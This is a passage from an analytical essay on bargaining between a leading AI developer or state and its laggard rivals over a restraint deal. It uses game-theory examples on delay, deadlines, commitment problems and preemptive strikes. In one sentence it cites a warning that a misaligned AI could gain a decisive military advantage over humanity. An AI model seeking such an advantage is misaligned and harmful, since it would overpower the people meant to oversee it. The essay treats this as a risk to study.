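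3. **Today.** A race leaves 80, worth 64 to the leader and 16 to the laggard. Waiting would bring the leader 55.8, so again it would race. A deal adds 20, or 10 each, and the split is 74/26.

Now suppose that a race destroys half of the value.

1. **Month 12.** A race leaves 40.5, worth 20.25 to each side. A deal adds 40.5, or 20.25 each, and the split is 40.5/40.5, as before.
2. **Month 6.** A race leaves 45, worth 29.25 to the leader and 15.75 to the laggard. The leader would do better to wait for 40.5. If the talks fail, both sides therefore expect 40.5 at month 12. A deal now adds only 90 − 81 = 9, or 4.5 each, and the split is 45/45.
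3. **Today.** A race leaves 50, worth 40 to the leader and 10 to the laggard. The leader would rather wait for 45. A deal adds 100 − 90 = 10, or 5 each, and the split is 50/50.

| Date of the deal | Race destroys 20%: leader/laggard | Race destroys 50%: leader/laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 74/26 | 50/50 |
| Month 6 | 55.8/34.2 | 45/45 |
| Month 12 | 40.5/40.5 | 40.5/40.5 |

The leader does best by settling at once, whether a race would destroy 20% or half of the value. In the 20% case, the leader loses 18.2 points by waiting six months, 7.4 because the total shrinks and 10.8 because its share falls from 74% to 62%. When a race would destroy half, the leader's share is 50% on every date, so it loses only because the total shrinks.

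The leader has an 80% chance of winning today in both cases, but it gets better terms only when a race destroys 20%, because only then would it carry out its threat to race. In the more destructive case, the laggard can see that the leader would rather wait than race, so it has no reason to offer more than 50 points. A myopic leader would expect 65, because it would put today's racing payoffs of 40 and 10 into Nash's formula.

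When the threat is believable, the leader's share of the total is

½ + (1 − d)(w − ½),

where w is its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the value that a race destroys. Here the lead improves the leader's terms only through w − ½, the margin by which its chance of winning exceeds an even one. The danger of the race reduces the effect of that margin. With w at 0.8, the leader gets 80% if a race destroys nothing, 74% if it destroys a fifth and 68% if it destroys two fifths.

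If d, the share of the value that a race would destroy, is high enough, the leader's threat is no longer believable. In this example, the threshold is about 44% today and about 31% at month 6. When d is between those thresholds, the leader has the most to lose from a delay, because its threat is believable today but won't be within six months. If d is 40%, for example, the leader gets 68 points by settling today and only 45 at month 6.

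### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The terms depend heavily on how the example treats threats. The leader gets 67 points today if a race would destroy 43% of the value, but only 50 if it would destroy 44%. The drop is so sharp because the example gives a believable threat full weight and any other threat none. Real laggards would be unsure how dangerous a race was and how the leader judged the danger, so the terms would probably change more gradually.

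The outside option principle removes this jump. If the two sides can keep exchanging offers on each date and are equally patient, the leader gets half of the total or its racing payoff, whichever is larger. When a race destroys 20%, the leader and its rivals split the total 64/36 today, 46.8/43.2 at month 6 and 40.5/40.5 at month 12. When a race destroys half, the splits are the same as before. Settling at once is still best for the leader, but in the 20% case its lead gets it only 14 points more than an equal share today, compared with 24 under the example's rule.

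The advice to settle early depends on the value of a safe outcome not growing. If a safe outcome were worth 100 on every date and a race would destroy 20%, the leader would lose by waiting, since its payoff would fall from 74 today to 62 at month 6 and 50 at month 12. If a race would destroy half, the leader would get 50 on every date and have no reason to hurry. Waiting could be better if a deal became more valuable with time, for example because better inspection methods made it safer. If a race would destroy 20% and a safe outcome were worth 110 from month 6 onwards, the leader could expect 68.2 at month 6 and the laggard 41.8. Those add up to more than the 100 available today, so no deal today could give both sides as much as they could expect by waiting.

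The leader also has to know its chance of winning a race. When a race destroys 20%, the leader's threat to race today is believable only if that chance is above about 70%, because otherwise it would do better to wait for the 55.8 points on offer at month 6. If its chance today had already fallen to 65%, it would get 60.8 points by settling now. In the example the chance is 80%, but a real leader knows the size of its lead only roughly, and nobody has a reliable way to convert a lead in months into a chance of winning.

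The results also depend on the assumption that the two sides divide the gain equally. Suppose the laggard is more patient and takes two thirds of every gain. When a race destroys 20%, the leader gets 70.7 today, 52.8 at month 6 and 37.8 at month 12, each a little less than under equal division. When a race destroys half, it gets 56.7 today, which is more than under equal division. Because the leader now expects poor terms later, waiting is worth only 36.75 to it, less than the 40 it can expect from racing, so its threat to race becomes believable. A leader that expects fair treatment later therefore has a weaker threat now. The 50/50 result is fragile, though in both versions the leader gets most by settling at once.

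Pressure towards equal shares, like the pressure Anbarci and Feltovich observed, could do more harm. Suppose a race destroys 20% of the value and the laggard concedes only half of the leader's predicted advantage over an equal split, offering 62 points instead of 74. The leader expects 64 points from racing, so it would refuse, even though the two sides would lose 20 points between them in a race.

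The example has two parties who can set their shares as finely as they like. Rubinstein's result of a single outcome does not carry over to three players. In an example by Shaked that the survey describes, any division can be an equilibrium as long as a share keeps at least half its value to each player after a round of delay. A similar problem arises with two players if they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and a round of delay reduces its value to them by less than 1%. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein think this case is unusual, but some terms of a restraint deal, such as whether inspectors may enter a laboratory, come in large steps. With several laggards or with terms like these, the example is a better guide to the leader's fallback than to the exact split.

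The figures for a deal today also depend on the signed shares being binding. If the laggard could reopen the terms after catching up, the leader's promised 74 points would be worth less than 74. The laggard also has to believe that the leader would race. When a race destroys 20%, the laggard's share of a deal is 26 points today, 34.2 at month 6 and 40.5 at month 12, so it gains from any delay the leader allows. It accepts 26 today only because it expects to get 16 if it refuses.

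## Judging whether the laggards will wait

A laggard that had all the facts, and believed the leader would race if talks failed, should settle at once. In the example above, it accepts 26 points today because refusing would leave it with 16. Yet bargainers often hold out even when delay badly hurts them. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) notes that labour disputes often end only after a strike, and that some international conflicts last for generations, even while the parties are officially negotiating. The leader therefore needs to know what could make a laggard wait.

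### Doubts about the leader and secrets of the laggard

When a leader tries to win support for restraint by stressing the danger of racing, its own threat to race becomes less believable. A laggard may even expect the leader to slow down without a deal. When staff of the leading companies ask for help building tools to slow AI development, as they did in "Pacing the Frontier", a rival could conclude that restraint is coming anyway and that it need not concede anything to get it. But a leader that is already racing can carry out its threat by continuing, so the laggard only has to believe that it will not stop.

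*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015) models how a threat to leave can become believable. In the model, some negotiators are obstinate and always carry out their threats. A rational negotiator can imitate them, and its opponent cannot tell the difference. If one player can also set its own deadline, the talks have a single efficient outcome and the balance of bargaining power shifts. A government that has let several of its own deadlines pass would find it hard to build a reputation for carrying out its threats.

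The laggard also has private information, such as the strength of its unreleased models and the number of chips it has. Yildiz describes such information as game theory's usual explanation for delay. A party with a strong position holds out to show that it is strong, or the other party makes low offers to find out whether it is.

Suppose a deal gives the two sides 100 points in total and a race gives them 80. If the laggard is weak, racing would bring it 15 points and the leader 65. If it has strong unreleased models, racing would bring it 35 and the leader 45. The leader can make one offer, and will race if the laggard refuses. Either kind of laggard would accept 35 points, which would leave the leader with 65. A weak laggard would also accept 15, leaving the leader with 85, but a strong one would refuse, and the leader would get 45. The low offer is better for the leader whenever it thinks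 the laggard is more than 50% likely to be weak. A leader can therefore reason correctly, make a low offer and still end up in a race that leaves the two sides 20 points worse off in total.

If the leader could make another offer after a refusal, a weak laggard might also refuse, hoping to pass for a strong one. One refusal is therefore poor evidence of strength, but continued refusal is better evidence because a strong laggard has less to gain from a deal and so loses less by waiting. The leader could also invite the laggard to show its unreleased models to a neutral evaluator. A strong laggard would have a reason to accept, unless it feared that the evaluation would expose its methods.

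### When both sides expect time to favour them

A laggard may also be too optimistic about catching up. Yildiz's 2003 paper *Bargaining without a Common Prior* shows when such optimism causes delay. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, which will shrink to 70 if they wait one period and to nothing after that. In each period, chance decides who makes the offer. Whoever makes the last offer can take all 70 points, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. If each side is certain it will make that offer, each expects 70 points from waiting. Satisfying both today would take 140 points, so they wait.

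The result changes if the talks can last longer. Suppose the sum shrinks from 100 to 70, then 49, then 34.3, and then to nothing, and each side is always certain that it will make every remaining offer.

1. In the last period, each side expects to take all 34.3 points.
2. One period earlier, each insists on 34.3 of the 49 points, so there is no deal.
3. When the sum is 70, both sides know that refusing means waiting until the last period. Each still insists on 34.3, but there is now enough for both. They agree, and the side that makes the offer keeps 35.7.
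4. Today, each side therefore expects 35.7 points from waiting. Together that is 71.4, less than the 100 available, so they agree at once.

Yildiz proves more generally that if both sides know they will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately, because neither has much to gain by waiting for an opponent that will be just as stubborn next month. His proof concerns optimism about shares in a future deal. He warns that a party may still wait if it is optimistic about an outside option that it expects to take. A laggard that is confident of winning the race may wait for this reason.

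His proof also requires that the sides do not change their minds much as they bargain. In *Waiting to Persuade*, he drops this condition and finds that delays can be long. Each side waits because it expects events to prove it right and persuade the other. A laggard that is sure of its next model expects the leader to accept equal terms after the release, while the leader expects the model to disappoint and the laggard to give in.

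Yildiz's formulas can be used to estimate how long this lasts. Suppose one side puts its chance of making any given future offer at 60% and the other puts its own at 80%, so their estimates add up to 140%. Both hold these beliefs loosely, as if each had seen only five earlier offers, and each round of delay shrinks the sum they are dividing by 1%. They agree after at most eight rounds. Their estimates still add up to about 115% by then, and their optimism would take 193 rounds to become too small to cause any delay. They settle much sooner because new evidence no longer changes their beliefs much. In AI, major releases every few months keep providing evidence that might change minds, so a laggard has a reason to keep waiting.

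The prospect of one decisive event can also delay a deal. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, assume that bargaining power stays the same until an important event resets it. Both sides know the current balance, but each expects the next event to favour it. They delay when they think that power will become much harder to change after a certain date. Suppose bargaining power becomes fixed on that date and each side expects to hold three quarters of it. If waiting loses less than a third of the value, each side expects to get more than half of today's total by waiting, so no split today can satisfy both.

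The same model gives the length of the delay. Suppose an event resets the balance about every six months now, but only once in ten years after a known date. Suppose also that each side expects an event to leave it with 75% of the power, and that delay reduces a deal's value at a rate of 20% a year. The two sides would then refuse every deal during roughly the last 14 months before the date, but would agree at once if they started talking earlier. A laggard that thinks automated AI research will soon permanently settle the order of the race might accept terms two years before that point and refuse them one year before.

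Elections may have a similar effect. Simsek and Yildiz cite Mayhew's (1991) finding that US Congresses between 1947 and 1990 passed 25% fewer important laws, on average, in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. A foreign laggard might likewise wait for the leader's next election. Lawmakers' worry about voters' reactions could also explain the pattern in Congress, even without optimism.

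### Deadlines, and whether to reveal them

In the Simsek and Yildiz model, a deadline works like a date on which power becomes fixed, because near the deadline the balance has little time left to change. Optimistic sides wait until then and settle on terms that reflect their power at that moment. In the summer of 2011, for example, Democratic and Republican leaders agreed to raise the US debt ceiling three days before the Treasury faced default. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, a survey of this research, Yildiz (2011) adds that such delays can be costly even though both sides know from the start that they will happen.

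Last-minute deals are common outside these models. Williams (1983) found that 70% of lawsuits in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements in laboratory experiments also bunched near the deadline. Changing the experimental conditions affected this bunching far less than it affected other features of the outcome.

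A tighter deadline does not reliably produce a deal, however. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* compared several levels of time pressure and found very similar opening proposals, concessions and settlements across them. Under more pressure, bargainers agreed on an equal split less often and failed to agree more often. Failures rose most among pairs whose opening proposals clashed most, and a leader and laggard may well be such a pair.

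The end of a lead is also not a true deadline. *Tik tok tactics*, a negotiation article from the business school Esade, distinguishes deadlines, which hurt every party if they pass without a deal, from losses that build up over time. When a lead runs out, only the leader loses bargaining power, so the laggard feels no pressure to settle before then. The date by which both sides expect AI to become dangerous would be closer to a shared deadline.

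This distinction matters for whether a leader should admit that its lead is ending. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment in which Francesca Gino and Don Moore tested the common advice that negotiators under time pressure should hide their deadlines. They varied the time pressure on negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's fallback was. Negotiators gained from revealing their final deadlines whether their fallback was good or bad, probably because a final deadline ends the talks for both sides, so the other side hurries too once it knows.

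Gino ran the deadline study and collected and analysed its data, according to a June 2024 note by Moore on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers. Other researchers have questioned the data in several of her other papers, and she has denied wrongdoing. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the deadline study is wrong. Moore had also reported benefits from revealing deadlines in an earlier article that he wrote alone, *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (2004).

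Theory also gives a reason to be open about dates. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) shows that a bargainer who has lost track of time may rationally reject a final offer just before the deadline. A laggard that does not know how close the deadline is might do the same.

So a leader probably gains by announcing dates that bind both sides, such as the day it will withdraw an offer, if it means to keep them. Announcing that it expects to lose its lead in six months, however, tells a laggard how long to hold out. But the leader cannot easily hide its shrinking lead, since rivals can run the same benchmarks on public models, and denying it was shrinking would make its other claims less believable. It may do better to show rivals what they cannot see, such as the strength of an unreleased model.

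### Several laggards

If there are several laggards, each can wait for the others to sign. A laggard benefits from its rivals' restraint even if it doesn't hold back itself, so it would rather stay out. The leader can insist that everyone sign, but then every laggard has a veto, and the last to sign can demand large concessions.

Suppose a deal that needs the leader and two laggards would give the three a total of 60 points more than they could expect from racing. The leader promises the first laggard 20 points, even if the second never signs. All 60 points now depend on the second laggard. If it and the leader split them equally, each gets 30, but the leader owes the first laggard 20 and keeps 10. Each laggard would rather sign second, for 30 points, than first, for 20, so both wait. The leader can avoid this by promising the 20 points only if the second laggard signs too. That leaves 40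 points to bargain over, and the leader and the second laggard get 20 each.

A deal could also go ahead without some of the laggards, but the signatories could then hold back only until the strongest outsider caught up. A deal between governments could cover more laggards, because Washington and Beijing could each bind several companies at home, although those in other countries would remain outside.

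Optimism also does more harm in larger groups. Ali (2006) revisits Yildiz's immediate agreement result with more parties. According to Yildiz's summary, even lasting optimism can then delay a deal, though for much less time than optimism that fades as the parties learn.

### A laggard that pauses first

Instead of waiting, a laggard could pause its AI development before anyone signs a deal. Supporters of this idea, which they call pausing from behind, argue that a laggard that is going to lose the race anyway is better off losing to a careful leader. Its pause takes pressure off the leader, which can then slow down and work on safety without losing its place.

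In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a laggard might gain by pausing. In the earlier example, with enmity at 0.8 and the leader's safety at 0.5, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the laggard's pause widens the lead from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader raises its safety to 0.75, and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.15, even though the laggard thinks the leader's victory is almost as bad as a disaster.

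But even a modest chance of winning would outweigh this gain. If the laggard had a probability q of winning by racing on, also at a safety level of 0.5, its payoff would be 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.10 + 0.4q, which exceeds 0.15 when q is above one in eight.

The argument works best for a laggard that has no real chance of catching up, prefers a world the leader controls to a catastrophe, and would get little from finishing second. The laggard does not need to be sure that the leader will pause in return, because even a small chance of a safer race is worth having if the laggard would lose anyway. The leader has a reason to pause only if it can see whether the laggard restarts, and could then restart too and stay ahead. It would lose that reason if a new method let the laggard leap forward during the pause.

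These conditions rarely fit a laggard that is closing the gap, which is the kind that worries a leader with a shrinking lead. Second place can also be valuable, because a slightly weaker AI may still earn money or help a country defend itself. The leader might use the reduced pressure to pull further ahead instead of working on safety, and a pause of a few months may be too short to make a dangerous system controllable. If there are several laggards, one that keeps racing can undo the others' pause. Pausing from behind is therefore more realistic for a distant laggard than for a close one.

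### Signs that a laggard is stalling

A leader cannot observe a laggard's motives, but they should affect its behaviour. A laggard with a real objection can usually name a change that would satisfy it and moves on once it gets that change, while one that is stalling tends to find a new objection. This is one way to test China's objections to American proposals.

A laggard that keeps postponing decisions until after its next model release, the opening of a chip factory or an election in the leader's country probably expects that event to improve its terms. If the event disappoints and the laggard then softens its position, it was probably delaying out of optimism. If it doesn't soften, it may be waiting for another laggard to sign first, or it may know something about its own progress that the leader does not.

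Continued development during the talks is weaker evidence that a laggard won't wait. The Soviet Union kept working on its bomb while it discussed the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, but the leading side usually keeps working too. A sharp increase in chip purchases or training runs after the talks begin is stronger evidence than steady growth.

The leader can learn more by proposing a short freeze on both sides while the talks continue, with checks that both accept. A laggard that wants a deal would lose little by agreeing, while one that is counting on catching up would lose months it needs. Refusal would not prove that a laggard is stalling, because one that wants a deal might fear that the freeze would become permanent or that the checks would expose its secrets. After a refusal, the leader could improve its terms slightly. A laggard that refused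 because it is stronger than the leader realised should accept once the offer exceeds what it expects from racing, whereas one that is stalling would probably ask for more.

Slow replies are a weak sign of whether a laggard will wait, since governments have to consult many people before they answer. But a leader that improves its offer every time a laggard goes quiet gives the laggard a reason to go quiet again. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong) examines millions of negotiations on eBay. The longer either party took to reply, the less likely the other was to make a counter-offer. When sellers delayed, the negotiation was more likely to fail, but when buyers delayed, sellers became more likely to accept the buyer's price. Haggling over goods is, however, very different from arms control.

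## Judging whether the leader would rather use its lead than bargain

A leader that has worked out what a deal is worth and how long its rivals may hold out must still decide whether it wants one. In the earlier example, the leader did best by settling at once, but only because the agreed shares were binding. No court can hold the United States or China to such a promise, and a laggard that has caught up can ask for new terms. Without binding shares, the leader may do better by racing, even when both sides would prefer a binding deal.

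### The case for never offering

The simplest argument against ever offering a deal is that the laggard may later take back what it concedes. In that example, when a race destroyed 20% of the value, a deal today was worth only 10 points more to the leader than racing. If the laggard later reopened the terms and recovered more than 10 points, the leader would have done better to race.

A deal can also weaken the leader even while both sides obey it, because the laggard can keep adding chips during a joint pause. If the deal then collapsed, the leader would resume the race with a smaller advantage than it had when it signed.

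The people who decide may also gain more from winning than their country or company does. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a country with two competing factions. If winning a war would help the faction in power stay in power, it may choose war over a settlement that would leave the country better off. A government facing an election, or the managers of a company, could prefer an AI race to a deal for the same reason.

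A leader that never offers a deal gives up the benefits of one and accepts the danger of the race. That can be rational if the laggard's promises are worth little, so the leader needs to know when that is the case.

### Why a stronger laggard's promise fails

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and there is therefore always some settlement both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot commit to not demanding more then. His model also fits a race that settles who controls advanced AI.

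Suppose control is worth 1 point per period, and each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so permanent control is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. A race settles control permanently and takes 1 point from each side. The leader would win a race today with probability 0.8, and a race in any later period with probability p. Until there is a race, the laggard proposes each period how to divide that period's point, and the leader either accepts or races.

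1. Racing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to the leader and 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the laggard.
2. From the next period on, racing is worth 10p − 1 to the leader. The laggard has no reason to leave it with more than that, whatever it promised earlier.
3. The laggard's best credible offer today is therefore the whole of the present period plus the leader's later fallback, which comes to 1 + 0.9(10p − 1).
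4. This is worth at least 7 only if p is at least 0.767.

If the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.7, the best credible offer is worth 6.4 to it, so it races. Both sides do worse than they would under a binding deal that gave the leader three quarters of each period's point, which would have been worth 7.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the laggard. If the deal weren't binding, the laggard could demand 0.4 of each point instead of 0.25 after the shift, and the leader would have to accept because racing would then be worth only 6.

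Fearon's general condition for the deal to fail is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the laggard's chances of winning now and in the next period, c is the leader's cost of racing, and δ is the weight of the next period relative to this one. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07 and the right side is 0.01, so the deal fails. The cost of racing has very little effect because a costly race also weakens the leader's threat later. Doubling the cost would lower the minimum chance of winning that the leader needs in the next period for the deal to hold only from 0.767 to 0.756.

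In this model, neither side is malicious, and both agree about the odds and understand each other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press hard anyway. Fearon claims only that this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

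The speed at which the lead shrinks matters as much as the total decline. If the leader's chance of winning falls gradually over three periods, from 0.8 to 0.767, 0.73 and then 0.7, the deal holds. The laggard concedes all of the first two periods and nine tenths of the third, and the leader never does better by racing.

The result also depends on who has the bargaining power after the shift. Fearon lets the rising side dictate terms. Powell shows more generally that a deal must fail only if the laggard's discounted later racing payoff exceeds its current one by more than the gain from a deal. When the leader's chance falls to 0.7, the laggard's racing payoff rises from 1 to 2, and 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 is less than the gain of 2, so a deal is possible. If the two sides split every later gain equally, a deal is possible as long as the leader's chance falls no lower than 0.667. At 0.7, the leader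 needs to expect only a third of the later gain for a deal to be possible.

Monitoring a deal might cost too much even if the laggard kept its word. Powell shows that states may prefer fighting if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the example, a race leaves 8 of the 10 points. If inspections, intelligence and keeping the capacity to restart quickly cost the two sides a combined 0.2 points a period, the deal would be worth no more than the race.

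### When the danger of racing rescues a deal

Unlike the wars in these models, an AI race may not give the winner lasting control and may end in a catastrophe that hits both sides. Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a misaligned AI could itself gain a decisive military advantage over humanity.

Suppose a race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and that a catastrophe leaves both sides with nothing. Racing now is worth 8(1 − r) − 1 to the leader. Racing in the next period is worth 10p(1 − r) − 1. The deal then survives if

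9p(1 − r) ≥ 8(1 − r) − 1.1.

The table gives the lowest chance of winning in the next period at which the leader would still accept a deal today. With a 20% risk, that chance is 0.736. For it to be as low as 0.7, the risk has to be about 35%. A higher risk helps so little because it also weakens the leader's later threat to race, and the laggard can exploit that. It helps far more if the leader can count on half of the later gain, since that gain grows with the risk.

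| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Laggard dictates later terms | Sides split the later gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.19 |

In the earlier example, the leader's chance fell from 80% to 50% within a year. If a period lasts a year, a deal survives that fall only if the sides split later gains equally and the risk of catastrophe is at least about 19%. A leader that expects the laggard to dictate terms would race in every case in the table.

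Treating a catastrophe as worse than defeat changes this less than one might expect. Suppose a catastrophe costs the leader 10 points more than defeat does, as much as permanent control is worth. With a 20% risk and a laggard that dictates later terms, the deal still fails at 0.7, because racing now is worth 3.4 and the best credible offer is worth 3.34.

Danger can also make a deal less attractive to the leader. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions, so a race next year would be riskier than a race now. If the risk is 10% today and 30% in the next period, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.7, racing now is worth 6.2 and the best credible offer only 4.5. The leader may then decide to race while its lead still lets it take precautions. But if both sides use the first period of a deal for safety research, and the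 risk falls from 30% to 10%, the offer is worth 5.8 and racing now only 4.6.

A deal is also easier to reach when a race is less likely to produce a clear winner. Rivals can copy or steal a model, so suppose that half of all races end with the two sides sharing control evenly. Racing now is then worth 5.5 to the leader, and the best credible offer at 0.7 is also 5.5, so the deal just holds.

The leader's choice depends on its own estimates of the risk and of how long a victory would last. A leader that trusts its own precautions will think the risk is low and see little reason to bargain, even if independent experts think it is much higher.

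### Evidence from experiments and history

Fearon's condition also implies that the two sides are more likely to race the more they care about the future. If the next period counted for 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the loss from racing were still 1 point, the leader would accept any fall that left it at 0.59 or above. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, caring more about the future usually helps players cooperate.

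Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this with 36 students in each of two conditions. Pairs divided a resource worth 1 point in each period. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. After a refusal, each player lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who got the whole resource. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on, so the other player was in decline. The probability that the game continued after each period was 0.3 in one condition and 0.7 in the other. In theory, the declining player should accept an offer of 0.73 in the 0.3 condition and refuse every first offer in the 0.7 condition.

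Once the subjects had some practice, they refused 51% of first offers in the short-future condition and 63% in the long-future condition. The difference was in the predicted direction but statistically weak (p = 0.08 on a one-tailed test). When the offer was at least half the resource, they refused 45% and 61%, a clearer difference.

Theory predicts no refusals in the short-future condition, so the many that occurred need another explanation. Proposers there offered 0.63 on average instead of 0.73, which gave many declining players good reason to refuse. A leader might likewise race because the laggard misjudged how much it had to concede early on, even though an acceptable offer existed.

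McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, reached a similar result with a different model, in which the two sides cannot make agreements about their arms. Subjects chose open conflict over settlement more often as the future became more important. Their preliminary slides from 2008, *Conflict and the Shadow of the Future*, list 72 subjects in sessions of 24, who earned $30 on average. These stakes are tiny, and no lottery in either experiment could destroy the resource for both players. The experiments support the claim that patience can make a declining side more aggressive, but they cannot show how leaders would weigh a shared catastrophe.

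Historians and political scientists disagree about how often such shifts lead to war. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one that a state starts to prevent its own decline. By contrast, *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) argues that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause preventive wars are exceedingly rare. An AI lead of months can disappear much faster than an economic one. A leader that wants to act on its decline can also keep developing AI instead of starting a war, and the political barriers to preventive war do not restrain that choice.

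### Bargaining over the shift itself

If the problem is that the laggard will be stronger later, the two sides could bargain over that future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this possibility to a model much like Fearon's, in which two states divide both a territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. In equilibrium, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up some of its resources today, which limits what it can demand later, so the other state no longer has to trust it.

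In the example, the laggard could accept limits that keep the leader's chance at 0.767 instead of letting it fall to 0.7. The laggard would have to concede the whole first period, but it would end up with 3 points, compared with 1 from a race. Fearon noted the same incentive for a rising state, which may avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. Chadefaux's examples include the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Germany's economy could grow, but its neighbours would have early warning if it began to rearm.

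Goldstein and Salib's joint American and Chinese laboratory would be a far-reaching version of this. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries could have the best one, and they would split the computing power needed to run it. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses that both countries would lose too much by giving it up. But the leader would surrender its whole advantage at once. In the example, a permanent half share of control is worth 5 points and racing is worth 7. Leaving aside any gains from pooling the two countries' talent, the leader would accept only if its chance of winning were 0.6 or lower, or if a race carried at least a 25% risk of catastrophe.

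Chadefaux also sets out where bargaining over power breaks down, and several of his limits apply to AI:

- **Knowledge.** A state cannot hand back skill or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill mostly works together with material resources, which a state can give up. A laggard that copies most of its progress is a harder case, because limits on its chips would delay it only a little.
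- **Jumps.** Some capabilities come all at once, such as a first nuclear weapon. The theft of a leading model's weights would be another such jump, and limits on chips could not be tuned finely enough to cancel it.
- **Mixed uses.** The same resource may serve both wealth and power. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and the chips that train military models also run ordinary businesses.
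- **Other rivals.** A laggard that weakens itself to satisfy the leader also becomes weaker against everyone else. In Chadefaux's model with three states, this cost can be large enough to cause a war.
- **Politics at home.** In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, whose signature on a naval treaty the army and many right-wing politicians saw as treason. A later government can also abandon limits that an earlier one accepted.

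When one resource provides both wealth and power, unequal patience can also prevent a bargain. A rising side that cares mostly about the present will not give up enough now to compensate a declining side that worries about the future. Chadefaux expects autocratic leaders to be more patient than democratic ones, so he considers a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. By this reasoning, a shrinking American lead over China would be less dangerous, because the declining side is the democracy. He admits that a government's patience is hard to observe, so the claim remains untested.

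### The laggard's temptation to strike while behind

The commitment problem can also tempt a laggard to attack first. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country that falls behind in the middle of a race has a strong incentive to attack the leader, because this may be its last chance to stop the leader from gaining permanent military supremacy. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

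A laggard that is catching up has little reason to strike, since its position improves if it waits. A strike becomes a danger when the laggard expects the gap to widen suddenly, for example because the leader is about to automate its AI research. Suppose control is worth 10 points to the laggard, and a strike loses the laggard 1 point whether or not it succeeds. If a strike has a 0.4 probability of success now and 0.1 after the leader's jump, it is worth 3 points now and nothing later. The leader cannot credibly promise to share anything after the jump, so the most it can concede is the present period, which is worth 1 point, and the laggard does better by striking.

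If the laggard lost more than 3 points by striking, it would be better off accepting the present period. The size of that loss is disputed. According to Goldstein and Salib, some commentators think a trailing country could disable the leader's AI by force without starting a full-scale war, but others contest this. The laggard would be strongly tempted if sabotage carried little loss and was hard to trace, but only weakly tempted if it would probably lead to war between nuclear powers.

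Bargaining can also fail if attacking first gives a large advantage. In Powell's model, no division satisfies both sides when 2f(1 − d) > d, where f is how much striking first raises a side's chance of winning and being struck first lowers it, and d is the share of the value that the conflict destroys. If conflict destroys a fifth, this happens when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars. Even in July 1914, he found no leaders who thought one side would attack however they settled their disputes. He thinks these advantages matter mainly because they leave fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

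A leader that plans never to offer a deal has to subtract the risk of a strike from the value of its lead. If there is a 20% chance that an attack will wreck its project, now or later, racing today is worth 5.4 points instead of 7. For the leader, this has the same effect as a 20% risk of catastrophe, so if the laggard dictates later terms, the strike risk lowers the minimum chance only from 0.767 to 0.736. A sprint can also provoke a strike, because it suddenly widens the gap, which is what a laggard fears most.

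## Choosing when to make the offer

A leader that prefers a deal to a race still has to choose when to offer one. In the earlier worked example, the leader did best by settling at once, because its chance of winning and the value of a safe outcome both fell with time. But that example assumed that a deal could start the day the two sides agreed. In practice the leader chooses one date for the offer and another for the start of the pause, and most of the reasons to wait are reasons to delay the pause, not the offer.

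### Early deals as insurance

As long as neither side knows who will win the race, a deal can insure both against losing it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, compares this to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a contract signed before lightning strikes, but not from one signed afterward.

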